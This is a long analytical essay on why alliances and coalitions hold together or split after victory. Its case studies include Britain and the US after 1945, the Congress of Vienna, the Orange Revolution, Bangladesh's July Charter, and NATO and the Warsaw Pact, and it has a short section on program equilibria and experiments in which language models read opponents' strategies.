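Britain remained an ally of the United States even though the United States had not kept its word. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 and 1944 to share atomic research, with full collaboration continuing after the war, but in August 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of this sharing. The United States had also stopped its wartime aid abruptly in August 1945. In return for a loan of $3.75 billion, it required Britain to let holders of pounds exchange them for dollars. Britain tried this in July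 1947 and had to give up within weeks.

The stronger partner was thus breaking promises and imposing hard terms, as one would expect from the commitment problem. In response, Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, but it otherwise drew closer to the United States. It had little to gain from a quarrel it could not win, and the Soviet threat made American help matter more than the harm done by the broken promises. A shift in power can therefore damage a partnership without ending it if the weaker partner's alternatives are worse.

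Ideology is a rival explanation, since the two democracies stayed together and the communist state left. Its effect is hard to separate from that of power in this case because both predict the same split. A shared ideology was not enough to keep communist states together. Stalin broke with Yugoslavia in 1948, and China and the Soviet Union were open rivals by the 1960s. A different ideology also did not always lead to Soviet control. Stalin let Finland keep its elected government after it accepted a treaty that met his security demands.

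Power alone doesn't explain why the Soviet army in Germany frightened Britain and the American army there did not. Nearness explains part of the difference, but American troops and bombers were based in Britain itself during the war, and few people in London feared an American invasion. Ideology affected what each government thought the others intended. According to the Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas, Stalin said in 1945 that whoever occupies a territory also imposes its own social system on it, which made any Soviet advance look permanent. The collapse of German power best explains why the coalition broke up when it did, and ideology helps explain which members ended up on the same side.

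### Devices that could make a promise binding

If partners fight because they cannot bind themselves, one remedy is to limit the shift in power. In the worked example, A would stay at peace if B could keep A's later chance of winning at 54% or more, perhaps by leaving A a key fortress. Polborn and Polborn mention an extension of the model by Acemoglu and his co-authors in which members can destroy some of their own power to make their alliances credible. A member of strength 5 who expects to grow to 8, alongside members of strength 3 and 4, would have to stay below 7. Such sacrifices are hard to sustain because a state that gives up strength to reassure one partner also becomes weaker against everyone else.

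Another remedy would be to let each partner see how the other will decide. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004 that players in a game might submit programs that can read each other's source code. In a program equilibrium, neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

The simplest case uses a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. With scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of this program get 3 each. A player who submits anything else makes the first program cheat, and so gets at most 1. Both players therefore cooperate even if they meet only once. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to destroy cooperation, even though it doesn't change what the program does.

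*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a sturdier program, which cooperates only if it can prove, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit it as long as everything the proof system proves is true. Two copies of the program cooperate if the permitted proof length is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

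The reason is a theorem in mathematical logic by Martin Löb. Let *S* be the statement that both programs cooperate. If *S* had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so *S* would be true. The programs can prove this conditional by reading each other's code. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" can also prove *S*. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate.

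The same reasoning can go wrong. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will cheat sounds friendlier, but if *S* now stands for both programs cheating, the argument shows that two copies of it will cheat. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) describes such reversals among institutions that can fully see each other's procedures, and warns that even the outcomes of single games remain poorly understood. How the cautious program fares against the friendly-sounding one was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it with a proof that a computer can check.

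Full transparency may not be necessary. Duclaux and colleagues also ran prisoner's dilemma experiments in which each program received only partial information about its opponent. More transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged in a simulated population where successful programs spread. These were small formal games, so they support the principle but don't show that real institutions could use it.

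Practical tests have had mixed results. In a 2013 tournament, anyone could enter a program that received its opponents' source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three finishers ignored that code and played randomly, because attempts to analyse it had failed so badly.

Language models are better at reading a partner's program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84% when almost every meaningful word was scrambled. This is impressive, but a partner that misreads about one program in eight could still make serious mistakes. Models did worse on programs that acted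 partly at random.

Glass replaced code with plain language. Nine written strategies took turns either splitting a sum equally or keeping it all, and Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and worked out what each strategy required. The winning strategy shared with exactly those that would share with it. Always keeping the money came last, just behind always sharing. Conditional sharing sacrificed little here, since the payoffs made one share received worth about five given. The model also carried out whatever the text required, so players could not write one thing and do another. This assumes away much of the commitment problem.

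Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied a situation closer to the one partners face after a victory. They had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, then rewrite them after seeing the results. Some agents had instructions to cooperate honestly, some to deceive when it was advantageous, and some to maximise their score. In a simulation of which types would spread, honest cooperation and deception were each stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but the score-maximisers displaced both in a more complex coin-collecting game. After the first round, the programs also relied less on reading each other's code and more on the other side's past behaviour.

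An agent that can rewrite its program after each round is committed only until the next round. In the worked example, B could solve the problem with a program that gives A 0.6 in every period, for payoffs of 6.6 for A and 4.4 for B. But A would have to know that it had read the program B was actually running, and that B could not replace that program after becoming stronger. Similarly, a government can show a partner its constitution but cannot easily stop future governments from amending it.

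## Whether partners agree on what should follow

Partners need fewer safeguards for a promise when both want what it commits them to. Coalition members who share principles for the settlement still have a common aim after victory, unlike those who shared only an enemy. This may be another reason some coalitions outlast their goal.

To explain what happened to his five great-power coalitions, Davis argues that allies fall out mostly because they disagree about what would make the postwar order legitimate, including who may govern a territory or change a border. Ideology also matters in his account, as it does in Walt's. He thinks that if the Soviet Union and its Western allies had agreed on such principles in 1945, their relations would probably have turned out quite differently.

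Historians often treat partners' cooperation as evidence that they agreed, then use that agreement to explain the cooperation. If partners count as agreeing whenever they stay together, no coalition could disprove the theory that agreement keeps them together. Davis seems to reason this way about the Crimean War. He credits the statesmen who won it with "convergent values" that helped them avoid a falling-out, but he also describes their ideas for Europe as incompatible. Britain wanted to promote liberalism, France nationalism, and Austria a return to solidarity among conservative monarchs.

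A fair test needs evidence of agreement that doesn't depend on how the partners later behaved, such as terms they wrote down before they won or surveys of what their followers wanted. It also helps to look at what the partners quarrel about, because if agreement is what matters, they should quarrel over questions they had left open.

### The coalition against Napoleon

Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed on much of the settlement while they were still fighting. In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make a separate peace, and the alliance was to last twenty years. In secret articles they also called for a federation of German states, an independent Switzerland, an enlarged Netherlands, and Italy and Spain free of French control after the war.

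The allies against Napoleon had not agreed on what to do with Poland or Saxony. Tsar Alexander I of Russia wanted nearly all of the Duchy of Warsaw, the Polish state Napoleon had created, as a kingdom under his own rule. Prussia was willing to give up its former Polish lands if it got all of Saxony, whose king had stayed on Napoleon's side too long. Austria did not want either power so close to it, and Britain thought Russia was becoming too strong. At the end of December 1814, Prussia's chancellor warned that if the others kept refusing Prussia's claim to Saxony, he would treat it as a declaration of war. On 3 January 1815, Britain and Austria signed a secret alliance with France, in which each of the three promised to provide 150,000 men. Within weeks, Prussia settled for a part of Saxony with about two-fifths of its people, and Russia settled for most of the duchy.

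So the partners did quarrel over what they had left open at Chaumont. But they had left it open because they already disagreed, so the gap in the treaty was a result of the conflict as much as a cause. The conflict was also about land and power. Davis, who finds no falling-out over spoils in any of his cases, mentions it only in passing.

Fear of France seems to have united the four powers, since they set aside their disputes as soon as Napoleon returned from exile. He found a copy of the secret treaty in Paris and sent it to Alexander, who stayed in the coalition anyway.

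After Napoleon's final defeat, Prussia, the Netherlands and some of the smaller German states wanted to annex large parts of France. The peace of November 1815 left France with its borders of 1790 but made it pay an indemnity and support an army of occupation. Davis takes this restraint as evidence that the victors cared more about a lasting peace than about who gained most. But the reasons he reports were largely practical. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, expected France to recover whatever the allies did, and thought annexations would give it a motive for revenge. Alexander wanted France to stay strong enough to worry Austria and Prussia, so that they would keep working with Russia.

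On the day they made peace, the four also signed the Quadruple Alliance. They promised to act together against a new French attack and to meet from time to time to discuss their common interests. These meetings grew into the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers consulted one another on major disputes. In 1818, at Aix-la-Chapelle, they agreed to withdraw the occupying troops early and invited France to join the meetings. Davis describes this as turning an alliance of four into an alliance of five. But the four also renewed their own alliance against France in a secret protocol, presumably because they still feared it.

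The powers soon disagreed about how to respond to revolutions. At Troppau in 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to intervene wherever a revolution threatened other states. Castlereagh had already rejected any such general right. Austria put down a revolution in Naples in 1821, and in 1823 France invaded Spain to restore its king's powers, over British objections.

The five powers could still cooperate on some questions. When Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, they negotiated its independence in London, although Britain and France had some sympathy for the revolt and Austria, Prussia and Russia had none. They shared a rule of procedure, that no power should change the 1815 settlement alone. This rule is probably the best evidence for shared principles, since governments that disagreed about the revolution still followed it. But the fear that France might otherwise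 take Belgium also helped them agree.

Fear of revolution is harder to classify, because a monarch who helped crush a revolt abroad was defending both a principle and his own throne. This fear kept the eastern powers together after Britain had distanced itself from them. In 1849 Russia sent an army to help Austria defeat a revolt in Hungary. Yet five years later Austria sided diplomatically with Britain and France against Russia, because Russian troops on the lower Danube alarmed it more than revolution did.

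The Concert broke down over the decline of the Ottoman Empire. Davis points out that the peacemakers at Vienna had provided no rules for this question, which fits his argument better than anything else in the case. But Austria and Russia became enemies even though they agreed on how states should be governed, so shared principles could not settle a conflict over territory that both considered vital.

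### Britain and France from 1919 to Locarno

Britain and France agreed after the First World War that Germany must not threaten Europe again, but not on how to prevent it. France wanted to annex the Saar, detach the Rhineland from Germany and collect reparations in full. Britain wanted the German economy to recover because it thought political stability depended on it. In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, to force Germany to pay, and Britain did not intervene. The Dawes Plan of 1924 eased the payments. In the Locarno treaties of October 1925, Germany accepted its western borders, and Britain and Italy guaranteed them.

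Davis reads the case as an example of allies with a common goal surviving a serious dispute about means. But a shared fear of Germany would have produced the same outcome, so the case is weak evidence for shared principles. The agreement was also narrower than it looked. Britain guaranteed France's border with Germany but not Poland's, and Poland's border mattered much more to France than to Britain.

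### Negative coalitions and the Orange Revolution

Researchers can rarely survey governments about their real aims, but they can ask the members of a protest movement what they want. Many such movements are negative coalitions, whose members agree on what they want to remove or prevent but not on what should replace it. The political scientist Robert Dix used the term in 1984 for the alliances that overthrew Latin American rulers.

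The best evidence comes from Ukraine. In November 2004 the authorities declared Prime Minister Viktor Yanukovych the winner of a falsified presidential election. Up to a million people protested in Kyiv, the Supreme Court ordered a new vote, and the opposition's candidate, Viktor Yushchenko, won it in December. Observers abroad saw the Orange Revolution, named after the colour of his campaign, as a triumph of democratic values.

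Beissinger (2013), in *The Semblance of Democratic Revolution*, checked this against two national surveys. The first covered 2,044 adults in mid-December 2004, before the new vote. The second covered 1,801 adults in March 2005 and included 357 questions on topics from land ownership to drinking habits. Beissinger counted people as revolutionaries if they had joined a protest and voted for Yushchenko in the final round. These people made up 18.6% of the March sample, and the table gives some of their answers from that survey.

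| Subject | Revolutionaries' answers |
|---|---|
| Whether Ukraine needs a multiparty system | Yes 34%, no 38%, don't know 28% |
| Foreign policy | Closer to the West 46%, closer to Russia and its neighbours 22%, independent 33% |
| Joining NATO | 30% in favour |
| Privatising large enterprises | 56% against |
| The outgoing president, Leonid Kuchma, rated from 1 to 10 | 93% gave him 3 or less |

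Revolutionaries were no more likely than other Ukrainians to favour a multiparty system. In the December survey, which asked for the two main reasons people had protested, two-thirds of the revolutionaries chose electoral fraud and only 40% chose defending "the values of a just, democratic society".

Beissinger also grouped 247 of the revolutionaries by their answers to nine policy questions. They divided into three groups of about equal size: nationalists who favoured the market, nationalists who opposed it, and socialists who preferred closer relations with Russia. All three groups gave Kuchma almost the same average rating (1.7, 1.8 and 1.7).

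The surveys have some weaknesses. In March, 62% of those who said they had voted claimed to have chosen Yushchenko, ten points more than his official result, so some people had probably joined the winning side after the event. Some who opposed a multiparty system may just have disliked the existing parties. The December question asked why people in general had protested, not why respondents themselves had. The March sample included about 335 revolutionaries, so the gap between 34% and 38% could easily be due to chance. But correcting for these weaknesses would not turn the third who supported multiparty democracy into a clear majority.

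The coalition's members shared a language and a national identity, as well as what they opposed. Among revolutionaries, 92% gave Ukrainian as their native language, compared with 31% of the revolution's opponents. Beissinger argues that this helped bring people with such different views together so quickly, but it did not keep them together.

Yushchenko became president in January 2005 and made his main ally, Yulia Tymoshenko, prime minister. They soon clashed over policy. She wanted to reopen some 3,000 privatisations, while he spoke of a few dozen, and he objected when her government capped petrol prices. She was also competing for influence with Petro Poroshenko, a businessman close to Yushchenko who had wanted her job and instead ran the national security council. In early September, Yushchenko's chief of staff resigned and accused Poroshenko and others of corruption. On 8 September Yushchenko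 dismissed Tymoshenko's government, and Poroshenko lost his post too. Two weeks later Yushchenko signed an agreement with Yanukovych, whom the revolution had kept out of office, to get parliament to approve a new prime minister.

Yanukovych's party came first in the 2006 parliamentary election, and he returned as prime minister that August. In 2010 he beat Tymoshenko for the presidency. In *From Viktor to Viktor*, Haran concludes that the revolution produced neither an effective government nor democratic checks and balances, and describes the country as sliding back into "soft" authoritarianism after the 2010 election.

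In the surveys, supporters were as divided over privatisation as the leaders were, which helps explain the split. But the surveys can't show that policy differences caused it. Tymoshenko and Poroshenko were fighting over power, and they might have done so even if everyone in the crowd had agreed. Nearly half the revolutionaries also said their vote for Yushchenko had depended on endorsements from other politicians, most often Tymoshenko, so the leaders could take many of their supporters with them when they split.

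Beissinger thinks the problem is common in revolutions that depend on filling a capital's streets within days, because organisers who need huge numbers cannot be selective about what people believe. A guerrilla movement, by contrast, has years to recruit, train and expel members. Of 42 successful revolutions since 1980, he counts 28 as urban. His detailed evidence comes from one country, but he cites surveys in Tunisia and Egypt after 2011 in which, again, only a minority of participants put political freedom first. He also notes that democracy lasted, helped by incentives from abroad, after the coalitions behind several of the 1989 revolutions fell apart. A negative coalition can therefore break up without undoing what it achieved.

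### Bangladesh since 2024

In Bangladesh, unlike in Ukraine, the partners tried to write down what should follow before they competed for power. In the summer of 2024, student protests against job quotas grew into a revolt against the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, and her party, the Awami League. She fled on 5 August. Two established parties that had governed together from 2001 to 2006, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) and the Islamist Jamaat-e-Islami, had backed the revolt. Some of the student leaders later founded the National Citizen Party (NCP).

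An interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus spent more than a year negotiating reforms with the parties. The result was the July National Charter, a list of about 80 legal and constitutional changes. According to Sen's *Reforms, referendum and roadblocks*, 26 parties signed it on 17 October 2025.

The BNP and Jamaat agreed on only some reforms. Both wanted to limit prime ministers to ten years in office and restore the neutral caretaker governments that used to oversee elections, according to The Indian Express' *Bangladesh voters backed a key reforms charter*. Both changes were responses to Hasina's rule. The parties disagreed about several rules that would constrain the next government, which the BNP had good reason to expect to lead. The charter recorded the BNP's objections in notes of dissent. It also allowed a party that won the election to follow its own position on a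 disputed point if its manifesto had included that position.

The allocation of seats in the proposed upper house of parliament mattered because, under the charter, amending the constitution would generally require a majority there as well as two-thirds of the lower house. Jamaat and the NCP wanted parties to receive upper-house seats in proportion to their votes. The BNP wanted to allocate them in proportion to lower-house seats and give the upper house no say over amendments.

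The BNP won 209 of the 297 seats declared in the election of 12 February 2026, or 70%, according to DW (2026). Prothom Alo's *Tension over the upper chamber, referendum, and July Charter* reports that it received 49.97% of the vote. In an upper house of 100 members, the BNP would have 70 seats under its own formula and 50 under the charter's, one short of a majority. Jamaat would have about 23 under the BNP's formula and 32 under the charter's. Each party's principle matched its interest, so we can't tell from the dispute whether principle or interest motivated them.

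Nearly 70% of voters approved the charter in a referendum on the same day. The new members of parliament then had to take a second oath, as members of a council that would carry out the reforms. The BNP's members refused, arguing that the existing constitution did not provide for such a council. A senior BNP figure told Sen that the oath would have bound them to the charter and overridden their notes of dissent. Jamaat and the NCP took both oaths but boycotted the swearing-in of the new prime minister, the BNP's Tarique Rahman.

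By then the partners of 2024 were in rival camps. The NCP had joined an 11-party alliance led by Jamaat, which won 77 seats and became the main opposition, according to Michigan Public (2026). Some of this is ordinary democratic competition, since parties that bring down an autocrat together are not supposed to govern together forever. But they were also disputing the rules of that competition, which they had spent a year trying to settle.

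In November 2026 the parties had a reason to reunite against their old enemy. Hasina, whom a tribunal had sentenced to death in her absence, said she planned to return in December, and violence broke out across the country. On 18 November Rahman asked the other parties to "once again unite in the spirit of 2024" against the Awami League, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Bangladesh PM seeks unity to halt Awami League's 'resurgence'*.

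Rahman's former partners were willing to talk, but on conditions. The NCP's Nahid Islam demanded that the government carry out the charter as voters had approved it and dissolve its own committee on constitutional amendments (*Nahid lays down terms for ‘genuine national unity’*, 2026). He suspected that the government would seek unity against the Awami League in December and then amend the constitution as it liked in January. Rahman met the NCP soon afterwards. On 27 November the 11 parties said they would join his national dialogue together, with the charter and the referendum as its basis (*July Charter, referendum must form basis of dialogue with government*, 2026).

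The renewed threat brought the partners back into negotiations within days, which nine months of arguing about the charter had not done, but it did not end the argument. Islam's suspicion also resembles a commitment problem, because the opposition's help would be less useful to the BNP once the danger had passed, and the BNP had enough seats to ignore the opposition.

### The advocacy coalition framework

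Public policy researchers have a more general theory of why shared beliefs should hold partners together. The political scientist Paul Sabatier proposed this theory, the advocacy coalition framework, in 1988 and developed it with Hank Jenkins-Smith. An advocacy coalition consists of people from different organisations, such as officials, campaigners, company representatives and scientists, who share beliefs about a policy and coordinate over many years.

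The framework sorts beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how much liberty matters compared with equality. Policy core beliefs apply to one field, such as whether air pollution is a serious problem and whether governments or markets should deal with it. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the legal limit for a particular pollutant. People change their secondary beliefs fairly easily but hold on to their policy core beliefs, so coalitions that share a policy core should stay together for a decade or more. Partners who share only a passing interest form what Sabatier called a coalition of convenience, and should separate when that interest changes.

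There are several reasons to expect partners who share beliefs to stay together. People tend to accept evidence that suits their beliefs and dismiss the rest, so partners who think alike usually interpret new events alike. People also tend to see their opponents as more powerful and malicious than they are, which Sabatier and his colleagues called the "devil shift". This makes changing sides unattractive. Partners who trust each other's aims can also spend less time bargaining and checking on each other.

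Early tests mostly supported the prediction. Jenkins-Smith and two colleagues (1991) coded what organisations told the US Congress about offshore oil drilling between 1969 and 1987. Environmental groups and oil companies stayed on opposite sides throughout, while some government agencies moved. Matthew Zafonte and Sabatier (2004) also found long-lived coalitions in hearings on car pollution from 1963 to 1989.

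These studies have the same problem as Davis. Organisations write testimony to persuade, so it may not reveal what they believe, and the researchers used it both to measure beliefs and to decide who belonged to which coalition. Simon Matti and Annica Sandström (2011) instead asked people involved in Swedish policy on wolves and other large carnivores whom they worked with and what they thought. People tended to work with those they believed agreed with them, and not especially with those they thought influential. Who worked together was related to policy core beliefs but had no clear connection with deep core beliefs. This is better evidence, but the survey was done only once, so working together may have made the partners think alike.

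None of these disputes had a clear end. The oil companies and the environmentalists were still fighting when the studies stopped. The results therefore show that shared beliefs help a coalition through a long contest, but they provide little evidence about what happens after a win.

It can also be hard to tell in advance which beliefs are core. In Bangladesh, the formula for allocating upper-house seats would determine whether the largest party could change the constitution alone, and neither side had given way by late November 2026. Yet such a formula looks like a detail on which partners should be ready to compromise. If an analyst called it a core belief only after seeing the parties fight over it, the argument would be circular.

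## Organisations that make staying together cheap

Partners who disagree about what should follow a victory may still stay together if they share an organisation that is easier to keep than to replace. Founding one can take years of bargaining over votes, budgets and headquarters, and members who dissolved it would have to repeat that bargaining if they later changed their minds.

### Why members keep a body they would not found today

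Let *v* be what an organisation is worth to its members each year, and *m* what it costs them to run each year. The one-off cost of founding it can be expressed as a yearly cost, *f*, equal to the interest on that sum. If founding costs 100 and borrowing costs 5% a year, *f* is 5. Members keep an existing organisation when *v* ≥ *m*, but would create it only when *v* ≥ *m* + *f*.

If *v* = 12, *m* = 10 and *f* = 5, the members gain 2 a year by keeping the organisation, but if it did not exist, founding it would leave them 3 a year worse off. For any *v* from 10 up to just under 15, they would keep the organisation but not found it. If an enemy's defeat cut *v* from 20 to 12, the organisation would survive, although nobody would found it any more.

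The founding cost matters because members would have to pay it again to replace the organisation. People often call this a sunk-cost argument, but it isn't one, since members who reason well ignore what they have already spent. A new organisation with the same running cost would have to be worth more than 17 a year to justify replacing the old one, so members can sensibly keep an organisation that suits them rather badly.

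It can even make sense to run an organisation at a loss. If *v* fell to 8, the members would lose 2 a year. But if they dissolved the organisation and the old danger returned, they would have to pay the 100 again. Keeping it for one more year is worth losing 2 if the chance of needing it again that year is above 2%.

The calculation so far treats the members as one, but each has its own benefits and costs. Suppose one member gets 5 of the 12 in benefits and bears 6 of the 10 in costs. That member would do better to leave, even though the organisation is worth keeping for the group as a whole. The others get 7 and bear 4, so they could keep that member in by taking on some of its costs.

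### Assets that outlive an enemy

The inequality doesn't predict how much an alliance will be worth once its enemy has gone, and it is easy to conclude afterwards that *v* must have exceeded *m* because the alliance survived. Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, raises this objection and tries to predict survival from what an organisation is equipped to do. She builds on her work with the political scientist Robert Keohane. As Davis summarises it, they distinguish alliances that only pool strength against a known enemy from those that also manage other risks, including the risk that members will fight each other.

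Wallander calls an organisation's rules, procedures and capabilities its assets. A specific asset suits one purpose, place or relationship and is hard to use for anything else. A general asset can do many jobs, though it may do each one less well. For example, American naval bases in the western Pacific are useful after the Cold War only if there is a new problem nearby, whereas aircraft carriers can sail elsewhere.

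An alliance may also have assets designed to manage mistrust between its own members. When West Germany joined NATO in 1955, it agreed not to create a general staff, which in effect put its armed forces under NATO's supreme commander. This arrangement reassured the neighbours Germany had recently occupied, and they had reason to value it whether or not the Soviet Union existed.

Suppose two alliances are each worth 20 a year and cost 10 to run. The first gets 8 of its value from assets useful only against the enemy, so it is still worth 12 when the enemy disappears, and it survives. The second gets 16 from such assets, so it is then worth only 4 and dissolves. The survivor can also save money by scrapping the assets it no longer needs.

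### What NATO dropped, kept and added

Wallander expected NATO to drop what it had built to counter the Soviet Union and to use its general assets for new purposes. Her account of the 1990s largely supports this.

| | NATO from 1990 to 1999 |
|---|---|
| Dropped or reduced | American troops in Europe, from 325,000 to 100,000; more than 500,000 European troops; 80% of deployed shorter-range nuclear weapons; 45 of 65 command headquarters |
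| Kept | The promise of mutual defence; the council of member governments; the integrated military command; common technical standards |
| Added | Partnerships with former enemies; mobile headquarters for missions outside members' territory; Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic as members |

The war in Bosnia was the first serious test. In 1992 and 1993 NATO's forces were trained only to defend its members' territory, and many officers from member countries did not want to take on peacekeeping. NATO also lacked light, mobile forces. But it had a staff that could plan a joint operation and a routine for getting governments to approve one. It carried out air strikes in 1994 and 1995, then led the peacekeeping force after the Dayton agreement ended the war.

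Many of the procedures and standards that NATO could reuse were mundane. Under its "silence procedure", the secretary general circulates a proposal and goes ahead unless a government objects. Governments dislike being the one to object, so these proposals tend to pass. When NATO began exercises with former Warsaw Pact countries in the mid-1990s, it had to share technical standards it had kept secret from them for forty years so that fuel hoses would fit.

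However, the officials Wallander interviewed said that NATO lasted until about 1993 mainly through inertia and American determination, and adapted only afterwards. Its general assets therefore better explain why members found new work for it than why they didn't dissolve it at once. Her evidence on motives comes from fifteen American officials and one analyst, most of whom had helped to make the changes and may have been inclined to think well of them. As she acknowledges, a single surviving alliance cannot show what happens to alliances with different assets.

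### Why the Warsaw Pact did not survive

The Soviet Union and its eastern European allies formed the Warsaw Pact in 1955. Like NATO, it had a joint command, regular exercises and common equipment. Its armies mostly used Soviet designs, so their weapons were probably more standardised than NATO's. If general military assets were enough to preserve an alliance, the Pact should have had a good chance of surviving.

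But a Soviet officer always commanded the joint forces, and the smaller members could do little to restrain Moscow. In 1968 Soviet troops and those of four allies invaded Czechoslovakia, another member. After the communist governments fell in 1989, the new leaders in Prague, Budapest and Warsaw wanted Soviet troops out of their countries. East Germany left in September 1990, days before German unification. The remaining members closed the military structure in March 1991 and ended the alliance in July, nearly six months before the Soviet Union broke up.

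The Pact had negative value for these governments because its main asset was a means of controlling them. Keeping it would have spared them the effort of founding a new alliance, but that could not make up for the loss of control. The contrast with NATO supports Wallander's view that sunk costs alone do not preserve an institution. It also shows that joint planning and common standards are worth little to members who don't want to act together.

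### The forecasts of NATO's decline

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and threats, expected NATO to fade as well. The National Interest's *Is There Life After Victory?* makes the balance-of-power argument that Davis tested, but notes that six years after the Cold War no member had moved to dissolve NATO. Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist of the time, called NATO "a disappearing thing", though he allowed that its name might linger. John Mearsheimer predicted that without the Soviet threat and the American "nightwatchman", western European states would again fear one another.

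NATO had 16 members in 1990 and 32 by 2024. None has left, and no two have gone to war with each other since the Cold War ended. Waltz gave no date for his forecast, so nobody can say exactly when it failed, but NATO fought over Kosovo in 1999 and later led a long war in Afghanistan, so it did not survive in name only. Mearsheimer's prediction remains largely untested because American troops stayed in Europe. Members did cut their forces once the danger receded, as realists expected, but the organisation did not disappear as they had also expected.

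### Other reasons NATO may have lasted

Waltz later argued that NATO survived because the United States wanted to keep its influence over Europe. Rynning's *The geography of the Atlantic peace* also starts from American interests, and argues that geography compels the United States to seek a balance of power around the edges of Eurasia. On this view, NATO's committees are a convenience, and the United States would have found another way to stay in Europe without them.

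Wallander replies that the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe also grew in the 1990s, with little American help. Their growth shows that institutions can adapt without American leadership, but not that NATO could have. The Western European Union, a defence pact among some of NATO's European members, closed in 2011. It had neither the United States as a member nor a military command like NATO's, so its closure doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

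*Why NATO Endures* (Thies, 2009) puts more weight on democracy. Thies argues that democracies disagree without fearing each other, and that regular elections give a government hope that a difficult partner will soon have a new leader. He adds that no elected leader wants to be remembered for wrecking NATO. Brookings' *NATO's Purpose After the Cold War* (2001) similarly describes the alliance as the main institution of a community whose members have ruled out force against each other, with the possible exception of Greece and Turkey.

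This fits Leeds and Savun's finding that democracies are less likely to violate their alliances. But Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO, and Greece was one from 1967 to 1974, so the alliance has survived without being wholly democratic. Elections can also replace a friendly leader with a hostile one.

The third possibility is that the Russian threat never quite vanished. NATO declared in 1991 that it no longer faced a massive attack, but Wallander reports that the small chance of Russia becoming a threat again was one reason the United States stayed committed. The eastern European countries that joined also had Russia in mind. In the earlier example, a 2% yearly chance of needing an alliance again was enough to justify running it at a loss.

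These explanations are compatible, and each covers something the others leave out. A remote Russian threat explains why members kept the promise of mutual defence, but not why they used NATO in Bosnia. American leadership helps explain both, though the United States could lead much more easily through a command that already existed. Democracy may explain why NATO's smaller members trusted that command, while the Warsaw Pact's smaller members did not trust theirs.

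### NATO in late 2026

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, NATO has again had an obvious adversary. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), its leaders called Russia a long-term threat and reaffirmed that an attack on one member is an attack on all. In *Assessing Ankara*, Gisclon (2026) judged the July summit a resounding success, "at least for now". The doubts are about the United States, which contributes more than any other member.

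In May 2026 NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that American forces in Europe would change gradually and that the alliance had to end its "unhealthy over-reliance on one ally" (Pala, *US adjustments in Europe to unfold gradually, 'in structured way'*, 2026). By June the United States had reduced what it offers for NATO's military plans, and European members were filling the gap, according to hirado.hu's *Mark Rutte szerint a NATO számíthat az Egyesült Államokra egy esetleges háborúban* (2026). Estimates of how much Europe and Canada raised defence spending in 2025 range from the $90 billion or more that Rutte mentioned to the $139 billion in The Brussels Times' *NATO faces shift as US pushes for 'fairer' security burden sharing*. Europe and Canada are taking over costs to keep in a member that thinks it pays too much, as the other members did in the worked example.

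Donald Trump met Rutte in Florida on 25 November. He said they had discussed the future of American troops in Europe "in great detail", and complained that allies had not helped enough in the conflict with Iran (Fakti.bg, *Trump*, 2026). In a joint statement, they urged Russia not to widen the war in Ukraine. Hours later Trump posted a version that also addressed the warning to Ukraine, according to Antena 3's *Politico*. *Politico* also reports that Washington had told allies it was postponing an announcement on troop withdrawals. On 2 December Rutte still called the United States "by far the most important ally" (Infostart, *NATO-ügyi közléssel érkezett Orbán Anita*, 2026).

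Trump's wish to acquire Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, is harder to reconcile with Thies's claim that democracies do not fear one another. In January 2025 he refused to rule out using force to get it. The United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement in September 2026 that expands American military access but leaves the island's status unchanged. NATO survived the dispute, but the United States had given Denmark, a fellow member, reason to worry about its territory.

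It is also uncertain how useful NATO's general assets would be without the United States. The supreme commander in Europe has always been an American, and Wallander notes that European members did not build much airlift because they expected the United States to provide it. The command can serve many purposes, but it depends heavily on one member. If that member left, the others would have to repeat part of the work of founding the alliance.

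### Do institutions hold allies together?

Davis offers a reason for caution about the whole argument. In the successful coalitions he studied, institutions mostly grew after victory. The regular meetings of the Concert of Europe followed Napoleon's defeat, and the Locarno system came seven years after the First World War. These institutions can't explain why those allies got through their first disputes. Allies who already want to cooperate may simply build more institutions, which would make the institutions a sign of cohesion rather than its cause.

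NATO is a partial exception, since its integrated command dates from 1951, four decades before the Soviet Union collapsed. But its members may have accepted that command because they were already unusually close. And in Leeds and Savun's study, treaties that required peacetime military coordination had a higher risk of violation.

Campbell (2019), in *Measuring and Assessing Latent Variation in Alliance Design and Objectives*, finds that states often form alliances for reasons other than pooling their strength, such as strengthening economic ties or promoting reform at home. The Organization of American States, which he describes as an alliance against Soviet expansion, turned to political and economic liberalisation after the Cold War. An alliance that starts with several purposes may develop more institutions and more reasons to continue.

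### How often international organisations die

Looking only at survivors such as NATO makes institutions seem more durable than they are. Between 1815 and 2005, governments founded 561 international organisations with at least three member states, regular meetings and a permanent secretariat. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) no longer existed. They had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had lasted less than two decades.

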